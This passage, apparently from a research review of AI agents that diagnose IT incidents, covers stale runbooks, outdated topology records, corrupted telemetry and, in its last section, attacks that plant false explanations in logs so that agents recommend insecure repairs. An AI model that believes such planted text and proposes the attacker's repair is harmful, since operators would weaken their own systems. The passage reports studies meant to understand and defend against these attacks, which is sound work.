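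| Average days to resolve an alarm ticket | 4.2 | 4.7 |

The paper's discussion section reports 28 change requests for the whole study, but its weekly figures add up to 49. According to the weekly figures, engineers edited the documentation less often after the agent began to propose edits. The number of tickets had doubled, which left engineers less time to write, and the most obvious gaps may already have been filled. The study had no comparison team without the agent, so it cannot separate these explanations.

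D'Antonio and Xie are optimistic, citing a downward trend in resolution times and praise from the engineers, but they concede that their measurements do not convincingly show more frequent or better updates. The average resolution time did not fall between the two phases, and it depends on many things besides the runbook.

The study also did little about outdated text. The second agent looked for missing procedures, not ones that had stopped working. D'Antonio and Xie acknowledge that stale advice may need a separate mechanism, and some participants suggested regularly auditing the runbooks against the current system. If someone adds a correct instruction without deleting the old one, the search can still find both.

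### When a wrong diagnosis becomes documentation

An agent that proposes edits can also make the runbook worse. D'Antonio and Xie's agent once proposed a step to check a log file that did not exist in that context, because it had generalised from another service's runbook. A reviewer caught the error. D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting an agent read its own feedback directly, because this may reinforce bad solutions. They base this advice on experience and report no measurement of the effect.

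Suppose that, during the checkout incident, an engineer follows the outdated page and fails over the database at 14:20. At 14:22 a colleague notices the small connection pool and restores its size, but doesn't mention this in the ticket. The ticket closes with the failover as the last recorded action before recovery. An agent reviewing it would find apparent proof that the failover worked, and might propose moving that step to the top of the page. The page would then look better supported the next time payments runs out of connections.

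A reviewer who checks the proposal against the ticket will not see the problem, because the ticket contains the same error. The reviewer would have to check the telemetry to see whether the failure rate fell after the failover or only after the pool grew. A search that ranks recent documents higher will also favour the false instruction, because it is the newest text in the runbook.

Even a few errors can matter, because a false instruction in a runbook is available in every similar incident until somebody removes it. If 20% of the 21 change requests in the second phase had been based on wrong diagnoses, and reviewers had caught 80% of those, about one false instruction would still have entered the runbook.

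People need to review edits to runbooks and wikis, but a review covers only what the reviewer checks. Edits are safest when based on a confirmed cause, such as one engineers have reproduced or reversed. A closed ticket doesn't confirm the cause, because it shows only that the incident ended.

### Whether to keep runbooks at all

Some vendors argue that teams should stop depending on handwritten runbooks. Traversal's *Why an AI SRE That Requires Thousands of Markdown Files* makes this case for the company's own product, an agent that builds a model of the system from telemetry and code. (SRE stands for site reliability engineer.) Traversal argues that documents become outdated as soon as the system changes, that experienced engineers never write down much of what they know, and that every new service adds more pages to maintain. It also points out that a model can state an outdated instruction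 confidently, which makes a wrong diagnosis sound authoritative.

These problems are plausible, but Traversal offers little evidence that its alternative solves them. Its claim that incidents at an unnamed cryptocurrency exchange could end more than 40% sooner is a projection. It also says that 85% of outages from human error involve staff ignoring procedures or flaws in the procedures themselves. The figure doesn't separate the two causes, and an outage caused by ignoring a good runbook is not an argument against having one. Traversal itself cites Google's report that playbooks made recovery about three times faster than improvising, and its product still reads a customer's existing runbooks.

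A July 2026 post from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) describes stale runbooks as "arguably worse than none" because they can lead to confident, wrong action. The post is based on conversations with engineers at an event in Bengaluru, not on measurements. It proposes a continuously updated map of code, infrastructure, telemetry and operational knowledge. The map would still include runbooks, but they would be connected to the live system and have a version history.

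Whether a stale runbook is worse than none depends on how often it is still right and how much harm it does when it is wrong. Suppose a correct runbook saves 20 minutes and a wrong one wastes 30. The runbook is then worth using if it is right more than 60% of the time. If a wrong one instead leads to a failover that takes four hours to repair, it has to be right more than 92% of the time. A runbook worth keeping for an agent that only reports could therefore be too dangerous for one that can act.

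D'Antonio and Xie, by contrast, argue for keeping runbooks and treating them like program code, tracking changes and reviewing every edit. People can then read the same instructions as the agent, and the team can replace the agent without losing those instructions. D'Antonio and Xie both work for Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud and AI services, although the system they tested was internal. The Content Wrangler blames the bad security advice partly on the retirement of an experienced reviewer whom nobody properly replaced. Its writer has clients in the field and so has a professional interest in documentation.

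Systems that use runbooks provide better evidence for keeping them. Roy and colleagues' agent started with no information about the team's systems or query language, yet with the team's article it consistently identified the cause in one type of incident. Mao and colleagues cut the time needed to carry out some guides by 32.9% to 70.4% by running independent steps in parallel. Neither result shows how the agents would have performed with outdated instructions.

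The case for abandoning runbooks is strongest for facts that an agent can look up, such as which database the payments service uses or how many connections it has. A written copy of these facts adds little and can go out of date. The case is much weaker for reasons and warnings. Telemetry may show that an encryption setting is off, but not that engineers turned it off to comply with a rule. In The Content Wrangler's account, the reason for that change existed only in a chat between two engineers who had since left the company. Getting rid of runbooks would not have helped, because the tool needed the missing explanation.

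## Out-of-date topology records

An agent could often query the live system to learn which services depend on which, but it usually starts from a topology record that a person or program compiled earlier and uses that to decide where to look.

### Where the records come from

A team can keep an inventory by hand, derive one from its deployment files, or build one from traces. A hand-kept inventory goes out of date whenever an engineer changes the system and forgets to record the change. Deployment files stay more accurate because engineers have to edit them to change the system, but they contain only the dependencies that somebody declared. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025), a paper on formal models of computer systems, notes that dependencies between services change while the system runs and often have no static configuration. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues,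 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a gateway calls a processing service only for some types of request, and nobody has registered the dependency.

A record built from traces contains calls that happened. In *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation* (2025), for example, each link in the dependency graph is a call that the tracing system observed. Nobody has to maintain such a record, but it omits services that produce no traces and calls that didn't occur during trace collection.

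Gaps in tracing can be large. In *TORAI*, Pham, Ha and colleagues (2026) counted the services without tracing in three demonstration systems that researchers widely use to test root-cause analysis. With default settings, tracing was missing from 4 of 11 services in one shop, all 11 in another, and 37 of 64 in a ticket-booking system. Pham and colleagues argue that real systems have similar gaps, because some components are closed-source and engineers lack the time to add tracing to every new service. The counts measure tracing coverage, not how often hand-kept inventories are wrong.

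### How a diagnosis uses the record

Some diagnosis systems use the topology record to limit the search. According to IBM, its Instana product starts from the services that raised alerts and gives the model only a small part of the graph around each one. *GALA* (2026) presents an agent whose reasoning steps must follow the service dependency graph.

Limiting the search has advantages. Jha and colleagues found that agents using the usual ReAct loop often never looked at the faulty component, even though the recorded links led to it from the symptom. They then had ordinary code direct the search along the graph, with the model evaluating one component at a time. On 35 test incidents, GPT-5.1's score for naming the right component in at least two of three runs rose from 8.6 to 86.1 out of 100. Part of the gain came from other features of the design, such as letting the model revise earlier judgements.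 However, an agent that relies this heavily on the graph is also more vulnerable to errors in it.

The record can also rank the suspects. A common method, personalised PageRank, imagines a walker who starts at the alerting service and follows links at random. Henry, Pradhan and Choukir (2026), in *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph*, use a version that gives service v the score

(1 − d) × Σ dᵗ pₜ(v),

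where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, pₜ(v) is the probability that the walker is at v after t steps, and d is a number below 1 that makes distant services count for less. A service that the walker cannot reach scores zero.

Suppose checkout divides its calls equally between payments and a catalogue service, and payments calls only the database. The table gives the scores with d = 0.85, leaving out the constant factor (1 − d). A walk ends when it reaches a service that calls no other service.

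| Topology record | Payments | Database | Catalogue | Retired fraud check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.43 | not listed |
| Link from checkout to payments missing | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | not listed |
| Extra link from checkout to a retired fraud check | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Deleting the link removes payments and the database from the ranking and doubles the score of the catalogue, which did not cause the incident. The extra link lowers every score by a third but still leaves payments tied with the catalogue. Practical methods also consider how abnormal each service looks. If payments had raised its own alert, the walker would sometimes start at payments, which would then keep a positive score even without the link.

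### When the link to payments is missing

A topology record can omit a dependency that exists, list one that no longer exists, or put a service in the wrong place. Omitting a dependency is usually the most damaging of these errors.

In the checkout incident, suppose the record lacks the link from checkout to payments. When the alert arrives at 14:05, the agent lists only checkout and the catalogue as suspects. The catalogue is healthy. The agent searches the change record for those two services and doesn't see the 14:02 cut to the connection pool, because that change belongs to payments. If somebody released a small update to checkout at 13:50, the agent may well blame it. The readings are all accurate, but collecting more of them may not bring the agent closer to the cause.

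An agent that rules payments out gives it odds of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. If the agent instead kept a 2% probability for payments, two independent pieces of evidence that each favoured payments by 18 to 1 would raise it to 87%. Besides keeping some doubt about the list, the agent needs permission to query services outside it so that it can fetch that evidence.

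Some designs let the agent add links that the topology record lacks. In Jha and colleagues' example, the gateway's traces show failed calls to the unregistered processing service, so the agent adds the missing link and investigates that service. The same would happen in the checkout incident if the agent read the traces of failed checkouts, which name payments. Other telemetry can sometimes substitute for traces. When Jha and colleagues removed traces from their tests, the results did not change significantly.

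Other designs make recovery harder. The system in *Simplifying Root Cause Analysis in Kubernetes with StateGraph and LLM* (2025) picks a new target if its conclusion does not explain the error, but it finds the path to that target in the same stored graphs. Riddell and colleagues instructed their models to locate the fault by naming an exact node in the supplied graph. If the faulty service is missing from that graph, a model that follows this instruction cannot give the right answer, even if it has worked out what happened.

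### Extra links and misplaced services

An obsolete link mostly wastes time. If the record still connects checkout to the retired fraud check, the agent uses a query or two to find that the service receives no traffic, then moves on to payments. These queries add up when the agent has a fixed limit. Roy and colleagues' agent, for example, had 20 rounds, and ten obsolete links at two queries each would use them all.

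An obsolete link can also lead the agent to suspect the wrong service. If the retired service is still running and producing errors because nobody maintains it, the agent sees a recorded dependency with obvious symptoms. But payments remains on the list, so evidence such as the change record can still correct the diagnosis.

When a topology record lists a service on the wrong machine, it omits a real link and includes a false one. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems via Cascaded Conditional Learning with Hypergraphs* (2025) explains that placement matters because a fault in one running copy of a service can affect others through calls, shared deployment and load balancing. Suppose the team moved payments from machine A to machine B last week, but the record still lists A. If B runs out of memory, an agent that checks the machine behind payments will look at A, find it healthy and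 rule out a machine fault. Because the reading from A is genuine, it seems to support this wrong conclusion. Wang and colleagues' model used the same kind of inference to rule out a machine.

### Experiments with damaged or missing graphs

No published study appears to have given a language model a stale topology record and measured how much accuracy it loses. Controlled tests that delete or add individual service links also seem to be lacking for methods without language models. Several studies are similar enough to be informative.

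Henry and colleagues at Cisco model diagnosis as a graph that connects observations to possible causes. They keep each observation with probability φ, and a link survives only if the items at both ends do. In a random graph where each item has c links on average, the evidence breaks into small, unconnected pieces once φ falls below about 1/c. With four links per item, the evidence would stay connected until about three quarters of it was lost. Their simulations approached the 1/c threshold.

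The model assumes random losses, but a stale record is most likely to omit whatever is new, and recent changes often cause incidents. The threshold also describes the graph as a whole, while a single cause may depend on one link, as payments does here.

Henry and colleagues also tested rankings on 451 incidents from the ticket-booking system. Walking against the direction of the links ranked the true cause first in 89.1% of cases, compared with only 12.6% for walking along them. The links clearly influence the ranking. However, the better method ignored the alarms, so its success may reflect the layout of this system and the choice of faults more than an ability to diagnose incidents.

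In *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?*, Buljić (2026) is much more sceptical that links help. He trained a neural network, not a language model, to rank services as likely causes of 375 injected faults from three systems, then trained an otherwise identical network that could not use information from neighbouring services. The score, which averages how often the true cause is in the top one, two, three, four and five, was 0.867 with the neighbours and 0.862 without, a difference well within the noise. He also found no reliable benefit from the graph in 90 further incidents with exact records of which machine each service ran on.

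Buljić's result does not show that a missing link is harmless. His networks scored every service, so removing the links could not remove the true cause from the list. The network without links was also trained without them, whereas an agent with a stale record has no warning that a link is missing. He also notes that the faults affect only five services in each system. A ranking based on how often each service had been at fault in training, with no telemetry at all, put the true cause in the top five 99.7% of the time, so links could add little on this test. On a system the networks had not seen in training, links raised the score from 0.512 to 0.613, but a simpler network without links reached 0.671. With only three systems, these differences are weak evidence either way.

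The contrast with the checkout incident suggests that the danger depends on how strictly the agent applies the record. A wrong link may matter little if it only shifts a ranking, but it can make the diagnosis impossible if it limits which services the agent may examine.

Pham and colleagues provide some support for keeping a way to diagnose faults that doesn't rely on the graph. Their method ranks services using whatever telemetry exists and doesn't need a call graph. On the shop with no tracing, it ranked the faulty service first in 84% of cases, while two methods that build their graph from traces could not run. On the ticket-booking system, where 37 services had no tracing, it did so in 77% of cases. The methods differ in many other ways, so the study does not isolate the effect of the missing services.

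The closest evidence on extra links comes from Khan and Farea (2026), in *eIRWR*. They simulated faults on service graphs from Alibaba's production traces and deliberately added a weak reverse link for each one-way link, so the walker could move in both directions. The table shows the effect on one graph of 11,966 services, with 200 incidents per row. The score is the average of 1 divided by the true cause's rank, so 1 means the true cause always ranks first.

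| How visible the fault is at its source | Score without reverse links | Score with reverse links |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.1) | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Medium (0.3) | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| High (0.5) | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Even this many extra links did not hide the cause, and they helped slightly when the fault was hard to see. But Khan and Farea designed the links to be useful and gave them low weights. An obsolete link could have the same weight as a real one, so it could do more harm.

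Khan and Farea also warn about methods that discard services that show little abnormal behaviour before ranking the rest. The service where a fault starts can look less abnormal than the services it disrupts, so a strict cut-off may remove the true cause, much as a missing link in the topology record does.

### Live discovery and stored records

A graph built from live traces avoids much of this staleness, but its coverage depends on how long the system collects traces. Khan and Farea rebuilt one Alibaba graph several times, using more of its trace data each time. The first 100,000 records contained 3,971 services. The first 5 million, about a quarter of the total, contained 17,468 of the full graph's 24,368 services and so missed 28% of them. The experiment was designed to measure computing speed, not coverage, but the counts show that a short collection period can miss many rarely called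 services.

Rarely used links are just as easy to miss. Suppose the payments service calls a refund service twice a day on average, at random times. A one-hour window misses that link with probability e^(−2/24), or 92%. A 30-day window almost certainly contains it if the system saves every trace. If the system saves only 1% of its traces to reduce costs, the probability of missing the link over 30 days is 55%. A failed collector could hide even a busy link.

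A longer window has the opposite fault, because a link the team removed yesterday stays in a 30-day graph for another 29 days. This is usually the better error for a list of suspects, because checking an extra one takes only a few queries, whereas the diagnosis can fail if the actual cause is missing from the list.

Some dependencies are used only during a failure, such as a backup database that the payments service contacts when the main one stops responding. Earlier traces would not contain that link. A deployment file might declare it, and traces from the incident might record it, so the agent benefits from reading both.

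*A Topology-Aware, Memory-Centric Architecture that Separates Root-Cause Derivation from Root-Cause Explanation* (2026) describes a system that combines live and stored records. The system rebuilds its live graph every few seconds, marks services as active, offline or deprecated, and saves snapshots. After a restart, it reads the stored topology first so that it has a graph before live telemetry arrives. This is better than starting with no graph, but until the live data catches up, the agent depends on a record that may be stale, possibly during an incident.

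A team can check its topology record by comparing it with a month of traces. A link that appears only in the traces probably belongs in the record. One that appears only in the record may be obsolete, or it may be a rare but real dependency, so someone should check before deleting it.

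## Monitoring data corrupted by accident

Comparing a topology record with traces works only if the traces are right. Before an agent can query telemetry, the service writes a record, a collector picks it up, and a store saves it under a name and a time. A fault at any of these steps can lose or change records while the service itself runs normally.

The table applies five common faults to the checkout incident.

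| Fault | What the agent finds | False conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|
| The payments log collector has stopped | No payments errors | Payments is healthy |
| The collector drops records when it is overloaded | A few payments errors | The errors are too rare to matter |
| The clock on the payments machine is five minutes slow | Errors starting at 14:00 | The errors began before the 14:02 change |
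| Database query times switch from milliseconds to seconds | A reading of 3 during a three-second stall | The database is fast |
| The collector runs on the machine that failed | Normal readings that suddenly end | The machine was healthy |

### Partial and mislabelled records

Log losses often grow during an incident because failing programs tend to write more lines. Suppose the collector forwards at most 100 payment errors a minute. In the checkout incident, 27 payments fail each second, or 1,620 of the 13,620 attempted each minute. With only 100 of those errors forwarded, the failure rate would appear to be 0.7% instead of 12%, and the agent might look elsewhere for the cause.

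Sampling is deliberate, but it can mislead an agent that doesn't know the sampling rule. A team might save every failed trace and only 1% of the successful ones. The store would then receive traces of 27 failed and 2 successful payments each second, so 93% of payments would appear to fail.

Clock errors can make a trace show an effect before its cause. If a call takes 5 milliseconds to reach payments and the payments clock is 20 milliseconds slow, the trace shows payments receiving the call 15 milliseconds before checkout sent it. *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that introduced clock differences into a working AI service. The traces contained no impossible timings like this when the clocks were synchronised, but they did when the differences were large enough. The service still worked normally, so its performance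 gave no warning that the traces were wrong. The experiment did not test whether a diagnosing agent would notice.

A change of units or labels is harder to spot because the readings can still look plausible. If an update renames a metric, a query for the old name may return nothing, or it may return readings only from copies of the payments service that don't have the update yet. In the second case, the agent would judge the whole service by the copies that haven't changed.

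### When the payments log goes silent

Suppose the payments log collector stopped at 13:58, four minutes before the configuration change. The alert starts the agent at 14:05, and the traces lead it to payments as before. It searches the payments log for errors since 14:00 and finds none. If it takes this to mean that payments is healthy, a network fault between checkout and payments would explain why checkouts are still waiting. The agent may then report a network fault without looking at the changes to payments.

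Searching for log lines of any kind would distinguish a stopped collector from a healthy service. If the payments service writes one line per payment, ten minutes should produce about 136,000 lines, so an empty log cannot come from a healthy service with a working collector. The check is much weaker for a program that rarely writes anything, since one that averages a line an hour has an 85% chance of writing nothing in ten minutes.

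Restarting the collector can corrupt the data in a new way. If someone restarts it at 14:20 and it skips the lines it missed, the payments errors will appear to begin at 14:20, eighteen minutes after the change that caused them.

A search that finds nothing is some evidence of health only if the agent completed it. For this reason, Du and colleagues recommend that the agent report a search it could not make as a limitation and not count the check as done. They also warn that a successful tool call does not prove that the agent obtained the observation it needed.

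One of the tool servers they describe returns a success flag with every result, and an explanation if, for example, it cannot reach the instrument's control server. A similar flag would help if the agent could not reach the log store, but not with the collector that stopped at 13:58, because the store would still be working and would correctly return no matching lines. To detect that failure, the agent needs to know when the store last received anything from payments.

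An empty error search is weaker evidence that a service is healthy if the collector tends to fail together with the service. Suppose that, when the collector is working, the search comes back empty 95% of the time for a healthy service and 2% of the time for a faulty one, giving a likelihood ratio of 47.5 in favour of health. If the collector is down 1% of the time regardless of the service's state, the ratio is still about 32. But if half of all service faults also stop the collector, the ratio falls to about 1.9, and the empty search is nearly worthless as evidence of health. This can happen when the collector shares a machine or a network with the service.

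Missing logs can themselves be a symptom of a failure. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark that replays recorded Kubernetes failures, tested eleven models and examined some of their wrong diagnoses by hand. Agents sometimes treated the lack of logs from a failed component as a lack of evidence rather than a clue to the failure. The sample was not random, so it does not show how often this happens.

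A service can also be unhealthy when its error log is accurate and empty. In another *Cloud-OpsBench* run, response times for a service's slower requests rose from about 2 milliseconds to about 4 seconds, but a search of its error log found nothing relevant. The program contained a deliberate three-second pause, which slowed it without producing errors. The agent correctly blamed an artificial delay but never looked at the code to confirm this.

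Agents can create misleading evidence themselves. Some agents in *Cloud-OpsBench* tested a connection using the wrong port, the number that identifies a program on a machine. The connection failed, and an agent could mistake its own error for a symptom of the incident.

### Dating the start of a fault

An agent that gets the start time wrong may rule out the change that caused the incident. Gopal and Krishnan found that a common source of such errors was a rule in their agent's five-step procedure. The rule was to prefer the component whose anomaly began earliest, which seems sensible because a cause comes before its effects.

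Each test case covered a 30-minute window, and the true start never fell on the window's edge. On one deployment, the agent placed 44% of its start times on the edge with the procedure, compared with 24% without it. On another deployment, the researchers deleted only the earliest-first rule from the procedure. The share on the edge fell from 53% to 15%, and the median error fell from 700 seconds to 34, within the benchmark's 60-second tolerance. The agent also solved 19 of 78 cases, up from 11.

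Gopal and Krishnan suggest that the first readings in a window were often still abnormal from the previous fault, because the benchmark introduces faults one after another. They did not test this explanation. The experiment also used one model, GPT-5.2, and ran the version without the rule only once.

If they are right, the telemetry was accurate and the agent attached it to the wrong incident. The same could happen in the checkout incident if the catalogue service slowed down briefly at 13:50 during a routine restart. An agent that dates the failure from the earliest anomaly would then dismiss the 14:02 change as too late to be the cause. A slow clock on one machine could have the same effect, so this rule is risky unless the agent has another reason to connect the early anomaly with the failure.

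### Experiments that remove telemetry

No published experiment appears to have measured how often a diagnosing agent goes wrong when a collector silently stops, a clock shifts or a unit changes. *Cloud-OpsBench* leaves missing and contradictory observations to future work.

In some tests, the agent can tell that evidence is missing. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) contains 126 diagnosis tasks built from real faults in telecom networks. In some tasks, the command that would reveal the fault directly is unavailable or fails, so the agent has to infer the cause from indirect commands. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, solved 47.6% of all tasks and ran about half of the checks that experts marked as necessary. Those figures combine tasks with and without the direct command, so they do not show how much losing it affects performance.

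In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) removed information much more systematically. They studied failures of AI agents, not IT services, and their main traces are synthetic. In each faulty trace, one of nine components chooses a reference to the wrong record. A later step follows the reference and changes that record, and a final check detects the mistake. The diagnosing model has to find the step that introduced the wrong reference.

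With complete traces, five models identified the right step in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. Zhu and Pu then made three reduced versions of the traces that omitted the details of the original choice. Two of these kept only fields that map directly onto common telemetry standards. The models still detected almost every failure, but they found its origin in at most 0.5% of cases, nearly always identifying the visible symptom instead. A working alert is therefore poor evidence that the telemetry is good enough for a diagnosis.

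Removing information did not always make the models perform worse. When Zhu and Pu hid tool inputs, outputs and state changes, four of the five models did at least as well as before. Riddell and colleagues got a similar result when they withheld genuine traces from their models. The effect of losing records depends on whether they identified the cause or mainly drew attention to its symptoms.

### Whether models recognise an unanswerable case

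Zhu and Pu also tested whether models would abstain, as instructed, when the data were insufficient to identify the cause. They made pairs of traces with different origins, then hid the fields that distinguished them, so that the model received the same input for both. Any single answer was unsupported, even if it happened to be right.

When the traces contained very little information, no model gave a valid single answer. The results were very different when the traces contained as much information as possible without revealing the origin. The table shows how often each model gave an unsupported answer to these fuller traces, and how often it abstained needlessly when the evidence did identify the origin. The stricter instruction told the model to rule out the alternative origins before answering.

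| Model | Unsupported answers, basic instruction | Unsupported answers, stricter instruction | Needless abstentions, basic instruction | Needless abstentions, stricter instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

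The models recognised an obvious lack of evidence but often missed a gap in a trace that looked complete. This is worrying for incident diagnosis, because a stopped collector may leave one log missing while the agent still has plenty of metrics and traces to read. The stricter instruction helped three models, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol abstain needlessly more often, which it already did in about a quarter of answerable cases.

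These rates are not estimates for IT incidents, because the models received one fixed trace and could not ask for more data, whereas a diagnosing agent can run another query. The agent benefits from this only if it recognises that it needs another query, which several models failed to do here.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Human responders also misread incidents, sometimes because of accurate observations. On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019. The company's own report, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05. The change made a query return duplicate rows, which more than doubled the size of a file used to detect automated visitors. The file exceeded a built-in limit, and the software that routes traffic crashed.

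The team at first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and then failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. This happened because the database regenerated the file every five minutes, and only the parts of the database that had received the change produced a bad one. Cloudflare's status page, which the company hosts entirely outside its own infrastructure, also went down. Prince writes that this was a coincidence, but that it led some of the team to believe an attacker might be targeting both systems.

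The status page's failure may be weaker evidence of an attack than it seemed, because any large outage sends many people to the page. The failure seemed to be independent confirmation because the page did not depend on Cloudflare's network. Prince does not explain why the page failed.

The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, says that the team wasted time looking for an attack and took 2.5 hours to find the faulty file. According to Cloudflare's timeline, the team was confident that the file was at fault by 13:37, roughly two hours after the investigation began and two and a half hours after the permissions change. The timeline does not show how much of the delay came from looking for an attack. For the first hour and a half of the investigation, it describes work on a storage service whose slow responses seemed to be the initial problem, but the crash was causing that service to fail.

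The outage also produced some misleading data. On an older version of the routing software, requests did not fail, but every visitor received a bot score of zero, so a missing score looked like a real one. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have blocked many genuine visitors. Cloudflare's debugging tools also used so much processor time collecting details of the errors that they slowed responses further, a symptom that the original fault did not cause directly.

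Coincidental anomalies can also mislead agents. When *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark that runs agents on live failures, added noise to its incidents, every combination of agent and model became less accurate at diagnosis. All the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure they were looking for, even when it was noise. Noise affected repairs less, because agents tended to abandon a wrong hypothesis when they checked whether their repairs had worked, a check that isn't available to an agent that only reports a cause.

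## Monitoring data poisoned by an attacker

An attacker can choose what a record says and make it fit the incident, whereas a broken collector damages records regardless of their content. The attacker doesn't need access to the monitoring system, because the service under attack copies text the attacker sends into its own telemetry.

### How an outsider's words reach the telemetry

Programs record failed requests in detail so that engineers can find out what went wrong. The records often include untrusted fields, such as the username in a failed login, the address of a missing page or the browser's user-agent string.

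An outsider can write to a log by making a request that fails. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested how far this can mislead a diagnosing agent in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (AIOps is short for AI for IT operations). The attack works only if the request produces a record, the record includes something the sender chose, and the agent reads it. Errors suit the attacker because programs tend to log them and agents look for them.

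The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which fields the service copies. Pasquini and colleagues built a tool that tries many fields automatically. In one run against a demonstration social network, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the planted text. Failed requests can also raise the error count enough to set off an alert, so the attacker may be able to trigger the agent as well as mislead it.

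Attackers can plant text in traces as well as logs, because traces can contain the addresses of requests, which the sender chooses. Metrics are mostly numbers, with little room for text, but an attacker can still push up an error count.

Older attacks on logs often hid an intrusion by forging extra lines or breaking the format. In this attack, the record is authentic and well formed, so checking its format would reveal nothing wrong.

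Manivannan and Alharthi compared six earlier systems for security investigation and response and found that none treated telemetry as untrusted. They warn that text planted in telemetry could shape an agent's report, send the agent outside its assigned investigation, or show an analyst invented signs of an intrusion. Their own prototype does not yet include the protection they recommend. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tests the same kind of attack on a model that reads security logs.

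### Orders and false explanations

An attacker can plant text that contains either instructions to the model or a false explanation of the incident. Security researchers call it prompt injection when the text tells the model to abandon its task and do something else. Such instructions look out of place in an error log, and developers train models to resist them.

An attacker can plant a false explanation that names a plausible cause for the errors and a repair that sounds routine but makes the system less secure. In the checkout incident, the attacker might use a planted username to blame the database version and recommend an older one with a known security flaw. An agent that believed this would still be doing the task its operator gave it, which was to report a cause and propose a repair.

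Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. In reward hacking, a system finds an easy way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. In an interview for CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Pasquini gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dust, so it puts the dust back on the floor and collects it again. The diagnosing agent also takes an easy answer, but one that an attacker has planted. Pasquini says the team began with ordinary orders and turned to false explanations because the orders almost never worked.

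### The AIOps attack trials

The 2025 version of the study tested two agent designs on each of two demonstration applications, a social network and a hotel booking service. One design was the usual ReAct loop, and the other was Flash, which also supervises the agent's workflow and uses lessons from past failures. Each design ran with GPT-4o and with GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to add a malicious source of software, roll a service back to a version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting.

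These choices make 24 combinations, and the researchers ran each five times. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. The attack succeeded in 107 of the 120 trials, or 89.2%.

Pasquini and colleagues published the final version at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. It adds an online shop and brings the total to 180 trials, but the overall result hardly changes.

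| | 2025 version, 120 trials | Final version, 180 trials |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Social network | 97% | 97% |
| Online shop | not tested | 92% |
| Hotel booking | 82% | 82% |
| ReAct | 90% | 91% |
| Flash | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 84% |
| Flash with GPT-4.1 | 76.7% | 82.2% |

The applications differed mainly in how much of the attacker's text survived. On the hotel service, the attacker could plant text only in the traces, which stored only the addresses of requests. Web addresses replace many ordinary characters with codes, so the text arrived badly distorted. The online shop produced a lot of telemetry that the attacker couldn't influence, and the agent sometimes read none of the planted records. The attack still usually worked there, with only about 5.5 planted records per 100 requests, compared with about 75 on the social network.

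Pasquini and colleagues conclude that more advanced agents are safer. Their results support this for more advanced models but not for more advanced agent designs, because Flash did about as badly as the simpler ReAct. On the hotel service in the 2025 version, GPT-4.1 took about twice as many rounds as GPT-4o and accepted the false repair in 21 of 30 trials, compared with 28 of 30 for GPT-4o. The longer investigations may have turned up more contradictory evidence, but the researchers did not test this. The trials are weak evidence of a general trend because they covered only two models, both from the same company.

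In the final version, Pasquini and colleagues also classified 20 failed runs by cause. The agent recognised an attack in only four. In nine, the planted text did not reach the agent. In the other seven, the agent read the text but ignored it or gave it little weight. The overall success rate implies 18 failures rather than 20, but the difference is too small to matter. When the agent read the planted text, the attack succeeded about 94% of the time.

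The attack also worked with a different alert and with no alert. In the main trials, the alert fired when more than 100 web requests failed in a minute. When an alert for failed logins replaced it, the attack succeeded in all ten trials against the Flash agent with GPT-4.1. When the same agent ran on a schedule with no alert, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials.

### How ordinary orders compared

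The researchers tested ordinary prompt injection by collecting ten standard malicious instructions and trying each three times. None succeeded. The agent identified the telemetry as malicious in 53.6% of runs, ignored the instruction in 42.9%, and ran out of rounds in 3.6%. These percentages fit 28 runs better than 30, so the researchers may have excluded two.

This test used only the social network, with ReAct and GPT-4o, and the model provider's external safeguards were turned off. In the 2025 version, false explanations had worked in all 15 trials of that combination. The fair comparison is therefore 100% for false explanations against 0% for orders, not 89.2% against 0%. With about 30 runs, the true success rate for orders could be as high as 10%, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

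The ten examples came from public sources, so the result provides little evidence about more carefully written orders. It does show that a test using only well-known orders can make an agent look much safer than it is, because such a test would have found no successful attacks on this agent.

### Genuine details in a false report

The agents often made the attacker's explanation more convincing. In one run, the attacker blamed the web server in the planted text but did not give its exact name or version. The agent looked up both and included them in its report.

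An engineer who checked the version number would find it correct and might trust the rest of the report. But the number shows only which version was running, not that that version caused the errors. In another report, the agent cited the traces it had collected as evidence for the false cause. It didn't mention that a visitor had written the relevant text, so the attacker's claim looked like an observation.

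In one recorded run, the agent had found nothing clearly abnormal in the metrics and planned to examine the logs of several services. After reading the planted text in the web server's log, it stopped investigating and wrote that it had identified the root cause and should submit its findings.

An engineer reviewing such a report can usefully ask which observation connects the named cause to the symptoms. In the checkout incident, the change record and the normal database load both support the true diagnosis. If the only evidence for a database fault is one sentence in a username field, genuine details about the database don't strengthen that diagnosis.

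### What the trials leave open

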